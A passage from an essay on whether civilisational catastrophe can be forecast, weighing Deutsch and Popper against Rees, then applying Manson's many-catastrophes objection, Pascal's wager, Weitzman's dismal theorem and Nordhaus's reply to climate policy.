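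Deutsch objects to the comparison with roulette because the future of civilisation depends on what people think and do, whereas nothing a roulette player thinks or does changes the odds. That dependence alone doesn't make the future unpredictable. Car accidents also depend on what drivers think and do, yet insurers estimate their odds well. Deutsch's better point is that a roulette player knows all the possible outcomes, while people have yet to create the knowledge that will shape civilisation's future. That makes civilisation's future a case of unawareness rather than, like roulette, a case of risk. People in 1900, he says, did not conceive of the internet or nuclear power at all, so they did not even consider them unlikely.

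### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

Popper directed his argument against what he called historicism, the belief that scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict its next stages. Marxism was his main example. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the version from his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which goes roughly as follows.

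1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can support historical predictions.
5. So historicism fails, because making such predictions was its main aim.

Popper's reason for step 2 is that we can't anticipate today what we will know only tomorrow. If someone in 1900 had worked out how to get energy from uranium, nuclear power would have been part of the knowledge of 1900. Popper admitted that this short version was not a proof. He had written a longer version, published in 1982, to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

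When Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, asked why the future of civilisation is unpredictable in principle, Deutsch answered with the example of energy. A forecaster in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, since physicists had only recently discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could supply energy. If she had somehow learned that nuclear power was coming, she might have predicted that people would burn much less coal and oil after 1950, and that carbon dioxide would not build up in the air. She would still have been wrong, because she could not have known that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear power. Political ideas can therefore upset a forecast as easily as scientific ones can, and so can mistaken ideas.

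Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper makes step 2 true by definition. If "future knowledge" means things that people will know later and do not know now, then nobody knows them now, but it doesn't follow that there will be any. The writer compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they will miss some exam questions, because nobody can know the right answer to a question they don't know the right answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The writer expects unforeseen discoveries to shape history, as they have before, but points out that this is a conjecture from experience and not a result of logic.

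The objection seems right, but it does little to help forecasters, because the experience behind the conjecture is extensive. Another point in the same article matters more to them, which is that people might know some things about the course of history even if nobody can know all of it. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. Popper allowed for this too, accepting in the same preface predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. He ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them.

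Rees said that one broad kind of event was about as likely as not. He did not try to predict the history of the twenty-first century. Popper's argument counts against his estimate to the extent that the event depends on future discoveries.

### Prediction and prophecy

Following Popper, Deutsch distinguishes prediction from prophecy. A *prediction* is a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation, meaning one that is hard to vary while still explaining what it is supposed to explain. A *prophecy* claims to know what nobody can know yet. He gave Walker an example of a good explanation from Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, written when nobody knew whether there was land at the South Pole. Verne argued that there must be, because the southern seas have far more icebergs than the northern ones, and icebergs break off glaciers, which form on land. This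 explanation is hard to vary because removing the land would leave the icebergs unexplained.

Almost every forecast depends partly on future knowledge. Deutsch says that even the orbit of Mars does, since people might one day learn how to move the planet and have a reason to. He still counts the astronomers' forecast of its orbit as a prediction, because moving Mars would take extreme changes in human affairs. He also accepts forecasts about the atmosphere, which, according to our best explanations, people are already changing and will change more. A prediction in this sense is a conjecture whose rivals have failed under criticism. It can still turn out false, but he thinks it is rational to act on it.

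So several forecasts of catastrophe pass Deutsch's test, at least in part.

| Forecast | What supports it | What depends on future discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| A charted asteroid will hit the Earth | The laws of motion and observations of its path | Whether people can deflect it |
| Carbon dioxide will go on warming the planet | The physics of the atmosphere and measured emissions | New sources of energy and ways of cooling the planet |
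| Terrorists will be able to make a germ that ends civilisation | The growing ease of biotechnology | Both the weapon and the defence |
| A particle accelerator will destroy the universe | A speculation about physics | Whether the danger exists at all |

Deutsch also praised a forecast of social collapse. In *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, Andrei Amalrik argued that it would not. Deutsch told Walker that the book explained why the Soviet system could not last and was only five years out, though the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, seven years after the date in the title. The end of a superpower depends on people's ideas and choices at least as much as a pandemic does. If Amalrik was making a prediction, Rees could also have been making one when he warned about biological weapons, provided that his explanation was good enough.

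Deutsch is much more hostile to numerical estimates of risk. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Walker asked whether such estimates should help people decide which dangers to address, and Deutsch answered "absolutely not". He made an exception for probabilities that come from a good explanation. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years, but not the chance that an object from another galaxy will. He thought Ord's book contained many good arguments and proposals, but that some of them were lost in what he called "the mist of prophecy".

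Deutsch is probably right that nobody can calculate a probability of one in six, or one in two. But a government still has to divide a limited budget between tracking asteroids and preparing for pandemics, and to do that sensibly it needs some view of how likely and how bad each disaster is. Deutsch would have the government treat each policy as a conjecture and choose the one that best withstands criticism. That is good advice, but much of the criticism will be about how likely each disaster is. Rees's 50% is best read as a rough summary of his arguments, which anyone who distrusts the figure can examine directly.

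The computer scientist Vaden Masrani has used Popper's argument to criticise longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the very distant future matter most. His essay *against longtermism* answers a paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who calculate that $10,000 spent on preventing a repressive world government would do as much expected good as saving 100 lives, while the same sum spent on malaria would save about three. Masrani objects that the malaria figure comes from careful measurement and the other from invented probabilities. He says that someone in the year 1200 could not have assigned the internet even a low probability, because she could not have conceived of it. He adds that there are infinitely many possible futures, so the share that end badly is undefined. After Masrani posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Max Daniel replied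 that there are many ways of defining probabilities on infinite sets, and another commenter said that the argument would also rule out expected values in many practical decisions. These replies address the point about infinity but not the one about the internet. A longtermist could say that the person in 1200 might have allowed for unimagined inventions in general, but she would have had no idea whether they would help or spoil her plans for the year 2000.

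### The claimed bias towards pessimism

Deutsch also claims that prophecy tends to err towards pessimism. His first example is a speech the physicist Albert Michelson gave in 1894 at the opening of a laboratory in Chicago. Michelson said that physicists had already found the more important fundamental laws, that the chance of new discoveries ever replacing them was "exceedingly remote", and that future discoveries would have to be sought "in the sixth place of decimals". Within a few decades relativity and quantum theory had replaced those laws. Michelson himself had found in 1887, with Edward Morley, that the measured speed of light stays the same when the observer moves, a result that later became central to Einstein's special theory of relativity.

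Michelson judged the future of physics by the physics of 1894, so he underestimated how much would change rather than overestimating any danger. The physics that proved him wrong also led to the hydrogen bomb, which is why Rees thinks civilisation was lucky to survive the twentieth century. If someone had asked Michelson in 1894 how physics might threaten civilisation, his answer would almost certainly have been far too optimistic.

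Deutsch's other main example, the economist Thomas Malthus, fits the claim better. Malthus argued in 1798 that population grows by multiplication and food supply only by addition. If the population doubles every generation while the food supply grows each time by its original amount, then after four generations there are sixteen times as many people and only five times as much food. He expected hunger, disease and war to end progress permanently. The population did grow much as he predicted, but food production grew faster. Deutsch argues that population growth was easier to foresee because it depended less on new knowledge, while the growth in food production depended on methods that nobody had invented yet.

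If the future is unknowable, it is unclear how Deutsch can know which way forecasts err. A forecaster who learns that her estimates are too gloomy can adjust them until she no longer expects to be wrong in either direction. Deutsch attributes the bias to people imagining the future with today's knowledge, which leaves out whatever will be discovered later. For that reason, they will miss future dangers as well as future remedies. The natural way to find out which omission is larger is to look at how past discoveries turned out, but Deutsch can't easily do that because he rejects induction, the practice of inferring that the future will resemble the past. He therefore needs to explain why discoveries should protect people more than they endanger them.

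Even a large bias might not change what people should do. Suppose new discoveries avert half of the disasters that careful people expect. Rees should then cut his estimate from 50% to 25%, but a 25% chance of disaster would still justify a great deal of effort to prevent it.

Deutsch is also suspicious of claims that the present is uniquely dangerous. He argues that if Rees is right and civilisation survives the century, it will have had two narrow escapes in a row, after the Cold War and now this century. By the same standard, the Second World War would be a third, and the catastrophe Malthus predicted would be a fourth. This is a fair reason to scrutinise anyone who says that the decisive moment has arrived. But Malthus's forecast was mistaken, so there was no catastrophe to escape. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people and, on Rees's own wording, might count as a disastrous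 setback.

Deutsch grants that Malthus and Rees did not intend to prophesy, but to warn that we are doomed unless we solve certain problems in time. He replies that this has always been true and always will be. In saying so he concedes a good deal, because people can learn from such a warning which problem to work on, as they did from the 1974 warning about CFCs. If everyone had trusted some later discovery to save the ozone layer, fewer people would have had a reason to look for substitutes.

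### Blind pessimism

Deutsch applies the same premise to precaution. He calls the precautionary principle of avoiding everything not known to be safe "blind pessimism". Its opposite, blind optimism, is acting as if one knew that the bad outcomes will not happen. His example, which he says may be unfair, is the judgement of the *Titanic*'s builders that she was "practically unsinkable". He accepts that nobody seriously recommends either as a universal policy, but thinks both often creep into people's plans.

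Deutsch argues that blind pessimists are themselves blindly optimistic, because they assume that what people already know and do hides no disasters. A blind pessimist would tell shipbuilders to keep to existing designs, because a disastrous maiden voyage can do more harm than a successful one can do good. But ships that break no records also sink, and there would be no existing designs if nobody had ever tried an unproven one.

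This is a form of the symmetry objection, and Deutsch supports it with history. Many cholera victims must have died within sight of a hearth where they could have boiled their drinking water. Most past civilisations have been destroyed, and he thinks nearly all of them could have saved themselves with slightly better farming, hygiene, weapons or government. He doubts that more caution about innovation would have saved many. He adds that blind pessimism is self-defeating. Our civilisation has not been following it, so adopting it would mean reining in progress as rapid as ours, which nobody has ever successfully done. A consistent blind pessimist would therefore have to oppose the attempt.

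A precaution can also cause a different catastrophe. Stephen Hawking advised people to avoid contact with extraterrestrials, who might treat us as Columbus treated the Native Americans. Deutsch replies that an otherwise harmless civilisation might send robots to mine a solar system it believed was empty, and kill everyone hiding there. Neither scenario is at all likely, but Hawking's advice addresses only one.

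Alan Forrester's *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* restates Deutsch's main point that any piece of knowledge might be mistaken, and that the consequences of a mistake can be arbitrarily large. This is true of both old and new practices, but it doesn't make them equally dangerous. A ship design that has crossed the Atlantic a thousand times has passed a test that a new design has not. But experience reveals sudden harms much better than slow ones, as the history of CFCs shows, so Deutsch's reply is strongest where an established practice might be doing slow damage.

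Deutsch is also replying to an extreme form of the precautionary principle. The Wingspread statement comes close to blind pessimism if it literally requires proponents to vouch that an activity is harmless, but the Rio Declaration requires far less. Deutsch objects to precautions that slow the growth of knowledge, but he welcomes those that add to it, including some expensive ones. He told Walker that people should develop defences against asteroids faster, and should at least acquire the knowledge to build a fleet of nuclear-powered spaceships in case something approaches from an unexpected direction. The spaceships would be a precaution against an object that nobody has identified.

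Deutsch also has an argument for innovation that goes beyond symmetry. He says that the harm from any innovation is finite unless it destroys the growth of knowledge, while the good can be unlimited. But the innovations Rees feared most are those that might destroy the growth of knowledge. If the good to come is unlimited, losing it would be an unlimited loss, so Deutsch has more reason than most people to fear a disaster that ends civilisation. Nassim Taleb and colleagues base their case for precaution on irrecoverable losses of this kind.

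### Whether the remedy comes first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning beneficial, but a black one would destroy the civilisation that drew it, and if people keep drawing they will probably get one. Bostrom concludes that avoiding this would take extraordinary policing or global government. Deutsch told Walker that this was a recipe for totalitarianism, and also for destruction, because only rapid growth of knowledge can save a civilisation. He thinks that every white ball drawn reduces the number of black ones left, and that fundamental knowledge in particular protects people against dangers they have not thought of yet.

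This is the explanation he needed for the bias towards pessimism, and it is partly right. Knowing how infections spread helps against diseases that do not exist yet. But some white balls turn others black. Fundamental research on the atomic nucleus in the 1930s made nuclear weapons possible within a few years. Deutsch also says that no civilisation has ever been destroyed by creating too much scientific knowledge. That is only partly reassuring, because hardly any civilisation before ours had enough scientific knowledge to destroy itself.

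Deutsch's case for faster research depends on knowledge protecting people from one another as well as from nature, as a comparison with asteroids shows. By his figures, an asteroid a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in 250,000 years, a chance of about 1 in 2,500 per century. If faster research raised the chance of a man-made catastrophe this century by even one percentage point, the added risk would be 25 times the risk from such asteroids. Deutsch lists other natural dangers, including supervolcanoes, ice ages and plagues, some of which are more frequent. He would also reject the one percentage point as prophecy.

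The order in which discoveries arrive therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a new weapon will become available in ten years and the defence against it in fifteen, leaving five years of exposure. If all research went twice as fast, the weapon would arrive after five years and the defence after seven and a half, so the exposure would last only two and a half years, which supports Deutsch. If only the defensive work went twice as fast, the defence would arrive two and a half years before the weapon, and there would be no exposure. If only the work on the weapon went twice as fast, the exposure would last ten years.

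Deutsch does not claim that the defence will arrive first. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he told Horgan that his optimism is the view that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge, which people can attain by reason and science. Deutsch's book makes clear that problems can be soluble without our being able to produce the solutions whenever we need them. He told Horgan that his greatest worry was that people with evil ideologies might get weapons of mass destruction, and that nobody had a plan for defending against them. In the conversation with Walker, he said that too few people were working on defences against artificial pandemics, but that far more people could work on defences than would ever want to attack. Their numbers would help, but an attacker needs only one germ that works, and the defenders do not know which one it will be.

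Deutsch and Rees have much the same fear about biological weapons. In their public debate, *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (Deutsch and Rees, 2015), Rees described himself as optimistic about technology and pessimistic about politics. Deutsch regards political institutions as a form of knowledge, which people can improve just as they improve their science. Rees doubts that they will do so soon enough. Popper's argument cannot settle this disagreement, because when people will learn to govern a dangerous technology also depends on the future growth of knowledge.

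## Climate policy: when the remedy might also be catastrophic

Deutsch replied to Hawking that hiding from extraterrestrials could also get everyone killed. The philosopher Neil Manson had made a general version of this objection in 2002. He was criticizing the *catastrophe principle*, under which we should impose the remedy whenever an activity might cause a catastrophe, however improbable. One of his examples was climate policy, because cutting fossil fuel use might conceivably lead to a disaster of its own.

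Some public arguments about climate have come close to this principle. Lambert (2009) recounts in *Climate Change and the Non-Sensical Precautionary Principle* that the columnist Thomas Friedman recommended "preparing for 1%", adapting a remark attributed to Vice-President Dick Cheney that a 1% chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon called for the same response as a certainty. The economist Paul Krugman wrote that the risk of catastrophe makes a stronger case for climate policy than the details of cost-benefit calculations. First Things' *Pascal's Green Wager* (2010) answered that this was an old-fashioned Pascal's wager.

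The charge fits Friedman better than Krugman, who relied on projections he thought came too close to doomsday numbers. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 justifies spending up to 10 to remove the risk. Someone who treats the loss as certain would spend up to 1,000. The catastrophe principle goes further, since it also applies to a one-in-a-trillion chance.

### Pascal's wager and the many gods

The catastrophe principle has the same structure as an argument Blaise Pascal made in the seventeenth century. Pascal argued that people who believe in God gain eternal happiness if God exists and lose little if he does not. He concluded that anyone who gives God any chance of existing should try to believe.

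| Choice | If God exists, or if warming is catastrophic | If not |
|---|---|---|
| Believe in God | Infinite gain | Small cost |
| Do not believe | No infinite gain, perhaps infinite loss | Small saving |
| Cut fossil fuels | Cost of the cuts | Cost of the cuts |
| Keep burning them | Infinite loss | No loss |

Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so the infinite entries determine the choice however unlikely they are. This makes the wager attractive to people who have to act before the science is settled. In *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, Haller uses reasoning parallel to Pascal's to argue for precaution without requiring confidence in the models that predict catastrophe. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Climate Wager* also recommends acting without proof, on the grounds that acting needlessly would cost comparatively little.

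The best-known objection to Pascal's wager is that other gods are possible. Turner and Hartzell write that, for all anyone knows, God rewards people who proportion their beliefs to the evidence and punishes those who believe in order to stay out of trouble. Believing then also carries a possible infinite loss. Manson's equivalent for climate policy, described in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall 2017), is that cutting emissions might cause a worldwide depression, which might bring militarists to power, who might start a nuclear war. This adds a column to the decision table for a rival catastrophe.

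| Choice | If warming is catastrophic | If the cuts are catastrophic | If neither is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut fossil fuels | Cost of the cuts | Infinite loss | Cost of the cuts |
| Keep burning them | Infinite loss | No loss | No loss |

Both choices now have an infinite expected loss, so the principle no longer supports cutting emissions. This would be true even if warming were a million times more likely than the cuts to end in catastrophe, because anyone who follows the principle ignores probabilities.

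According to *Final paper for PHIL321*, Zhao's student essay on Manson's argument, Manson concluded that a possible catastrophe cannot compel us to impose a remedy unless we know that the remedy is not itself catastrophic. A supporter of the principle could amend it to exempt any remedy that might cause a catastrophe. But if a bare possibility of catastrophe is enough, every remedy is exempt and the principle never requires anything.

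With finite losses, the same table gives an answer. Suppose that either catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000 and the cuts themselves a loss of 4. If burning fossil fuels has a 1% chance of causing catastrophe and cutting them has a 0.1% chance, the expected loss is 10 from burning and 5 from cutting. If the chance from cutting is 0.7%, the expected loss from cutting is 11, and burning is better. So Manson's objection defeats a rule that ignores probabilities, but it leaves open whether governments should cut emissions. Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, consider the many-gods objection a formal problem for Pascal rather than a substantive one. That description fits the climate version, whether or not they are right about Pascal.

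### Other disasters and other technologies

The Project Syndicate essay *Precautionary Absurdity* raises a similar objection to calls for drastic measures against climate change. It lists asteroids, pandemics, wars, famines, volcanic eruptions and ice ages, and adds that many other disasters remain to be imagined. Nobody can afford to prevent them all, so people have to weigh how likely each disaster is and what its remedy would cost. This is correct, although the Rio Declaration already asks only for cost-effective measures.

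The essay also describes a physical process by which climate policy could cause a catastrophe of its own. Warm, humid air melts the low edges of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, but it also drops more snow on their high interiors. The essay claims nobody knows which effect is larger. If the snowfall effect is larger, China and India might impoverish themselves by giving up coal and also make the sea rise faster.

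This rival story was worth raising, and unlike Manson's, it can be tested by measuring the ice. The evidence has gone against it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, reported in 2021 that the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets had both lost mass between 1992 and 2020, because melting and icebergs removed more ice than snow added. The panel expects both sheets to keep losing ice this century.

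The philosopher Steve Clarke extended Manson's objection to cover calls to halt research on artificial intelligence and nanotechnology. Clarke thinks that any principle strong enough to justify giving up such research gives contradictory advice. Giving up nanotechnology, for example, might leave people defenceless in some later disaster. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argues in *Precautions & nature* that strong precaution forbids the steps it requires. Weaker principles avoid the contradiction, but Clarke thinks they don't justify giving up the research.

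Clarke's dilemma is hard to escape when the technology does not exist yet, because there is little evidence to distinguish a plausible disaster from an invented one. It is less forceful once researchers can test the steps that would lead to the harm. A principle could then require more than a bare possibility of harm but much less than proof.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman tried to derive a case for precaution from ordinary economics. Economists usually judge a risky choice by its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman examined what this method implies when nobody knows how likely the worst outcomes are.

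He began with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. From 22 studies cited by the IPCC in 2007, he took a 5% chance that it exceeds 7°C and a 1% chance that it exceeds 10°C. After allowing for gases that warming would release from permafrost and other stores, he arrived at a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". Their crudeness was part of his argument, since people have never observed such temperatures and cannot learn from experience how likely they are.

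The theorem depends on an assumption about how much people mind losing consumption. Weitzman used the utility function U(C) = C^(1−η)/(1−η), where C is future consumption as a multiple of today's and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, which he considered plausible, utility is −1/C. Doubling today's consumption raises utility from −1 to −0.5, and halving it lowers utility to −2. Further growth can add no more than another 0.5, while utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

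It also needs a fat-tailed distribution, one in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls off slowly. The bell curve, or normal distribution, has thin tails. Conte and Kelly (2021) give the chance of a value more than three standard deviations above its mean as 0.13%. But using this figure requires knowing the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the outcomes are, and Weitzman assumed that people have to estimate it from limited data. The true spread might be larger than their estimate. When they allow for this, the bell curve turns into a Student *t* distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has fatter tails. More data makes these tails less important, but they remain fat with any finite amount of data.

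An invented example shows how the expected loss can become infinite. Two forecasts each give a 1% chance that consumption falls to half its present level. Each further halving is a quarter as likely as the one before in the first forecast, and half as likely in the second.

| Consumption left | Loss (1/C) | Chance falling fast | Chance × loss | Chance falling slowly | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
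| 1/2 | 2 | 1% | 0.02 | 1% | 0.02 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 0.25% | 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.02 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 0.0625% | 0.005 | 0.25% | 0.02 |
| 1/16 | 16 | 0.0156% | 0.0025 | 0.125% | 0.02 |

If the chance falls fast, the total never exceeds 0.04, however many rows one adds, but if it falls slowly, every row adds another 0.02 and the total has no limit. In Weitzman's model the chance falls more slowly still. Far enough out in the tail, another halving of consumption is almost as likely as the last one, so the loss grows faster than its chance shrinks.

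Weitzman stated the result for a slightly different quantity, the amount of present consumption that people would give up for one guaranteed extra unit in the future. This equals β∫e^(−ηy)f(y)dy, where y is the logarithm of future consumption, f(y) is its probability density and β is a discount for time. As y goes to minus infinity, e^(−ηy) grows exponentially. A bell curve with a known spread shrinks faster than this exponential grows, so the integral is finite, but the Student *t* density shrinks only as a power of y, so the integral is infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem.

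Weitzman did not think anyone should pay an infinite price. To get a finite answer, he set a floor under consumption at the level where civilisation ends, and tied it to a parameter λ, which measures how much consumption society would trade for a lower chance of its own end. With η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ). A λ of 100 matches common estimates of the value of one statistical life, relative to a person's consumption, and puts the floor at about 1% of present consumption. Weitzman thought the value for a whole civilisation was presumably much higher.

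In his example, λ is 1,000 and there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. Extinction has a utility of zero, and consuming C has a utility of 1,001 − 1/C. With today's consumption set at 1, expected utility under the risk is 0.995 × 1,000, or 995. Without the risk, one-sixth of today's consumption would give the same utility, so society should be willing to give up 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. The figure is 33% if λ is 100 and 98% if λ is 10,000. The bound removes the infinity, but the answer depends heavily on λ, and nobody knows its value.

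Weitzman's argument gives grounds to doubt that unknown effects cancel out. If consumption might equally well double or halve for unforeseeable reasons, the possible loss of utility is twice the possible gain, so the uncertainty itself lowers expected utility. This favours the remedy only if the remedy leaves people less exposed to disastrous surprises. Weitzman asked how the tail risks of climate change compare with those of nuclear power, geoengineering and carbon storage in the ocean floor, and said he did not know the full answers. He thought that, given the theorem, people should be more cautious about emissions, but he could not say how much more.

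### Nordhaus's reply

The climate economist William Nordhaus accepted that extreme outcomes can matter a great deal but doubted that they make the expected loss infinite. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) compares the problem to writing a building code for an earthquake zone. Suppose that planners consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, and ban building within 100 metres of the fault. If they then consider rarer and larger earthquakes, the distance will normally level off. If the dismal theorem applied, it would grow without limit, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000.

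Nordhaus rejects the assumption that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. If it were, the world would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. Societies tolerate very small risks when removing them would be ruinous. Weitzman could agree, since he had put a floor under consumption for this reason, but he would add that nobody knows where the floor is.

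Nordhaus also shows that the theorem's infinite loss arises only if the tail is fat enough relative to the degree of risk aversion. In the table above, even the chance that falls fast has a fat tail by most definitions, but its total is finite. He then looks for evidence that the climate's tail is thin enough to keep the loss finite. In an Antarctic ice core covering 400,000 years, temperature and carbon dioxide rise and fall together. Warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the correlation exaggerates how much warming carbon dioxide causes and can serve as an upper limit. He suggests ruling out a climate sensitivity above about 12°C.

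Weitzman had partly anticipated this. He wrote that even if physics set a maximum temperature, nobody would know how much harm the highest temperatures would do. That seems right for a limit as high as 12°C.

To find out how far consumption might fall, Nordhaus examined economic disasters in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods and by more than half in about 1%. He described the tail with a parameter, lower for fatter tails, that he took to be about 3. He concluded that Weitzman's quantity would be infinite only if risk aversion (η) were at least 4, which he thought was higher than people normally show.

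His margin is probably narrower than this. Under the usual definition of that parameter, the quantity becomes infinite once η reaches the parameter's value, which is 3 here. Nordhaus's estimates from the very worst disasters were about 2.3 or 2.4, with wide margins of error, and Weitzman's η was 2. The disasters were also national, so the rest of the world could still trade and send aid.

Nordhaus's most useful point for comparing a danger with its remedy is that the dismal theorem does not include the effects of policies. If we can't prevent the worst asteroid strikes, they should not affect our decisions, however terrible they are. Climate policy should therefore depend on how much emissions cuts would change the chance of the worst outcomes.

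Extreme outcomes can dominate a decision even when no infinite values are involved. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, Quiggin (2018) notes that the IPCC calls an outcome "extremely unlikely" if its probability is 5% or less. By that standard, most accidents people insure against are extremely unlikely. He attributes around half, or even more, of the expected welfare loss from climate change to unlikely, extreme outcomes.

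### Comparing two infinite losses

Suppose that each halving of consumption adds 0.02 to the expected loss from burning fossil fuels, as in the slow column of the table, and 0.01 to the expected loss from cutting their use. After any finite number of halvings, the expected loss from burning is twice as large. But with no limit on the number of halvings, both totals are infinite, so their difference is undefined. If Weitzman's theorem held without a bound for both the activity and its remedy, expected utility could not rank them.

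Setting a floor on consumption makes the two policies comparable again. If civilisation ends at a thousandth of present consumption, which is about ten halvings away, the totals are 0.2 for burning and 0.1 for cutting. The ranking can still depend on the floor. Suppose the cuts add only 0.01 at each of the first seven halvings but 0.1 at each one after that, because they are very unlikely to go wrong but would go wrong completely if they did. With ten halvings, the cuts total 0.37 and become the worse choice. If the floor is 1% of present consumption, which is fewer than seven halvings away, the cuts remain the better choice.

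Rendall points out that infinite stakes would also make every other act equally good. He borrows an example from the philosopher Alan Hájek, in which someone ignores Pascal's wager and goes out for a hamburger. That person might still end up believing in God, so going out for the hamburger has infinite expected value too. Similarly, burning as much coal as possible might provoke voters into electing a Green government, or benevolent aliens into rescuing the climate.

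### Wagering with finite stakes

Rendall defends a wager with finite stakes. The ruin of the planet would be far worse than any disaster in recorded history, but it would not be infinitely bad. Even small probabilities of it therefore matter a great deal, and so do the differences between them. Either cutting or increasing emissions might impoverish people permanently, but he thinks increasing them is much more likely to do so.

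He also argues that people should not simply act on the theory they find most convincing. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of your house burning down this year at 1 in 10,000, and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. You are 60% confident that the first is right. Insurance costs $200, and the payout would be worth $500,000 to you. If you trusted only the first adviser, the expected payout would be $50 and you would refuse the insurance. Weighting both advisers by your confidence in them gives an expected payout of $230, so you should buy it.

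The same reasoning can support very strange precautions. Rendall considers the possibility that television broadcasts will attract aliens, who might destroy the Earth or save it from some other threat. The two chances are unlikely to be exactly equal, and the stakes are so large that a vague hunch that destruction is slightly more likely could be reason enough not to broadcast *The Simpsons*. Rendall admits that this looks absurd but does not reject it out of hand. He points out that the physicist Arthur Compton was right to consider whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, even at odds of about three in a million.

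Physicists could work on Compton's question, but nobody has a comparable question about the aliens. Rendall relies on this difference elsewhere, when he limits strong precaution to a few threats with a well-understood mechanism. He recommends Hans Jonas's rule of thumb, which gives well-grounded fears more weight than hopes, because he thinks it gives better results than calculating each case afresh. In most other cases, he says, we have no more reason to think that acting is riskier than to think that abstaining is. The rule gives no guidance when both options carry a well-grounded threat, so we then have to go back to comparing probabilities.

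### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner also limits when precaution should guide decisions. He defends maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, but only under certain conditions, most of which he adapted from John Rawls.

| Condition | How far it holds for gradual cuts in emissions |
|---|---|
| People have no reliable probabilities | Partly: they have some for moderate warming but not for the worst outcomes |
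| They care little for gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees | Probably in rich countries, less clearly where people still lack cheap energy |
| The other options could end unacceptably | Yes, if extreme warming is a realistic outcome |
| Only realistic outcomes count | This decides whether Manson's nuclear war belongs in the comparison |

The last condition lets Gardiner leave out the nuclear war if nobody has a realistic account of how cutting emissions would cause it. Without that condition, Manson's objection would defeat Gardiner's argument too, because the worst case of cutting emissions would be as bad as the worst case of burning fossil fuels.

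The rule is for people who have no reliable probabilities. They can still call an outcome unrealistic, even if that amounts to giving it a low probability, because the judgement can be rough. A doctor may be unable to say whether the chance of a side effect is 1% or 10%, and still rule out effects that the drug has no plausible way of causing. Turner and Hartzell's "threshold problem", the question of how much evidence makes a threat genuine, has no exact answer, but it matters less when one threat has far more evidence behind it than the other.

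The drawback of requiring a realistic mechanism is that it excludes the unknowable impacts of the activity as well as those of the remedy. In 1960 nobody could have described how chlorofluorocarbons would destroy ozone, so the test would have permitted them.

### Whether the evidence is on a par

The first step from fossil fuels to catastrophe, warming, is very well established. In its sixth assessment, published between 2021 and 2023, the IPCC called it unequivocal that human influence has warmed the planet. Its best estimate of climate sensitivity is 3°C, and it considers a value between 2°C and 5°C very likely, meaning a probability of at least 90%. Weitzman's estimate of a 5% chance of more than 7°C therefore looks too high today, though the IPCC does not rule out values above 5°C.

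The later steps are much less certain. Nobody has a well-tested account of how warming would bring down civilisation, and most versions involve failed harvests, migration and war. Manson's story also involves war, so anyone who dismisses the end of his chain as guesswork should be equally sceptical about the end of the warming chain. The two are best compared on their first steps.

Manson's chain begins with emissions cuts causing a worldwide depression. The IPCC's 2022 report on reducing emissions reviewed models in which governments act together to keep warming below 2°C. World output in 2050 was 1.3% to 2.7% lower than it would otherwise have been, before counting the climate damage avoided. Output at least doubled between 2020 and 2050 whether or not governments acted. Real policies are clumsier than modelled ones, but even if the loss were ten times the higher figure, output in 2050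 would still be almost one and a half times its 2020 level. A loss that large would be serious, especially for poor countries, but it would not be a depression.

A government that banned fossil fuels within a year could well cause famine, because they still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy and farmers depend on them for fertiliser, machinery and transport. Some kinds of geoengineering also carry a credible risk of catastrophe. If people cooled the planet by reflecting sunlight while greenhouse gases kept building up, and then suddenly stopped, much of the suppressed warming would arrive quickly. So Manson's objection has force against some climate policies, but very little against cutting emissions over several decades.

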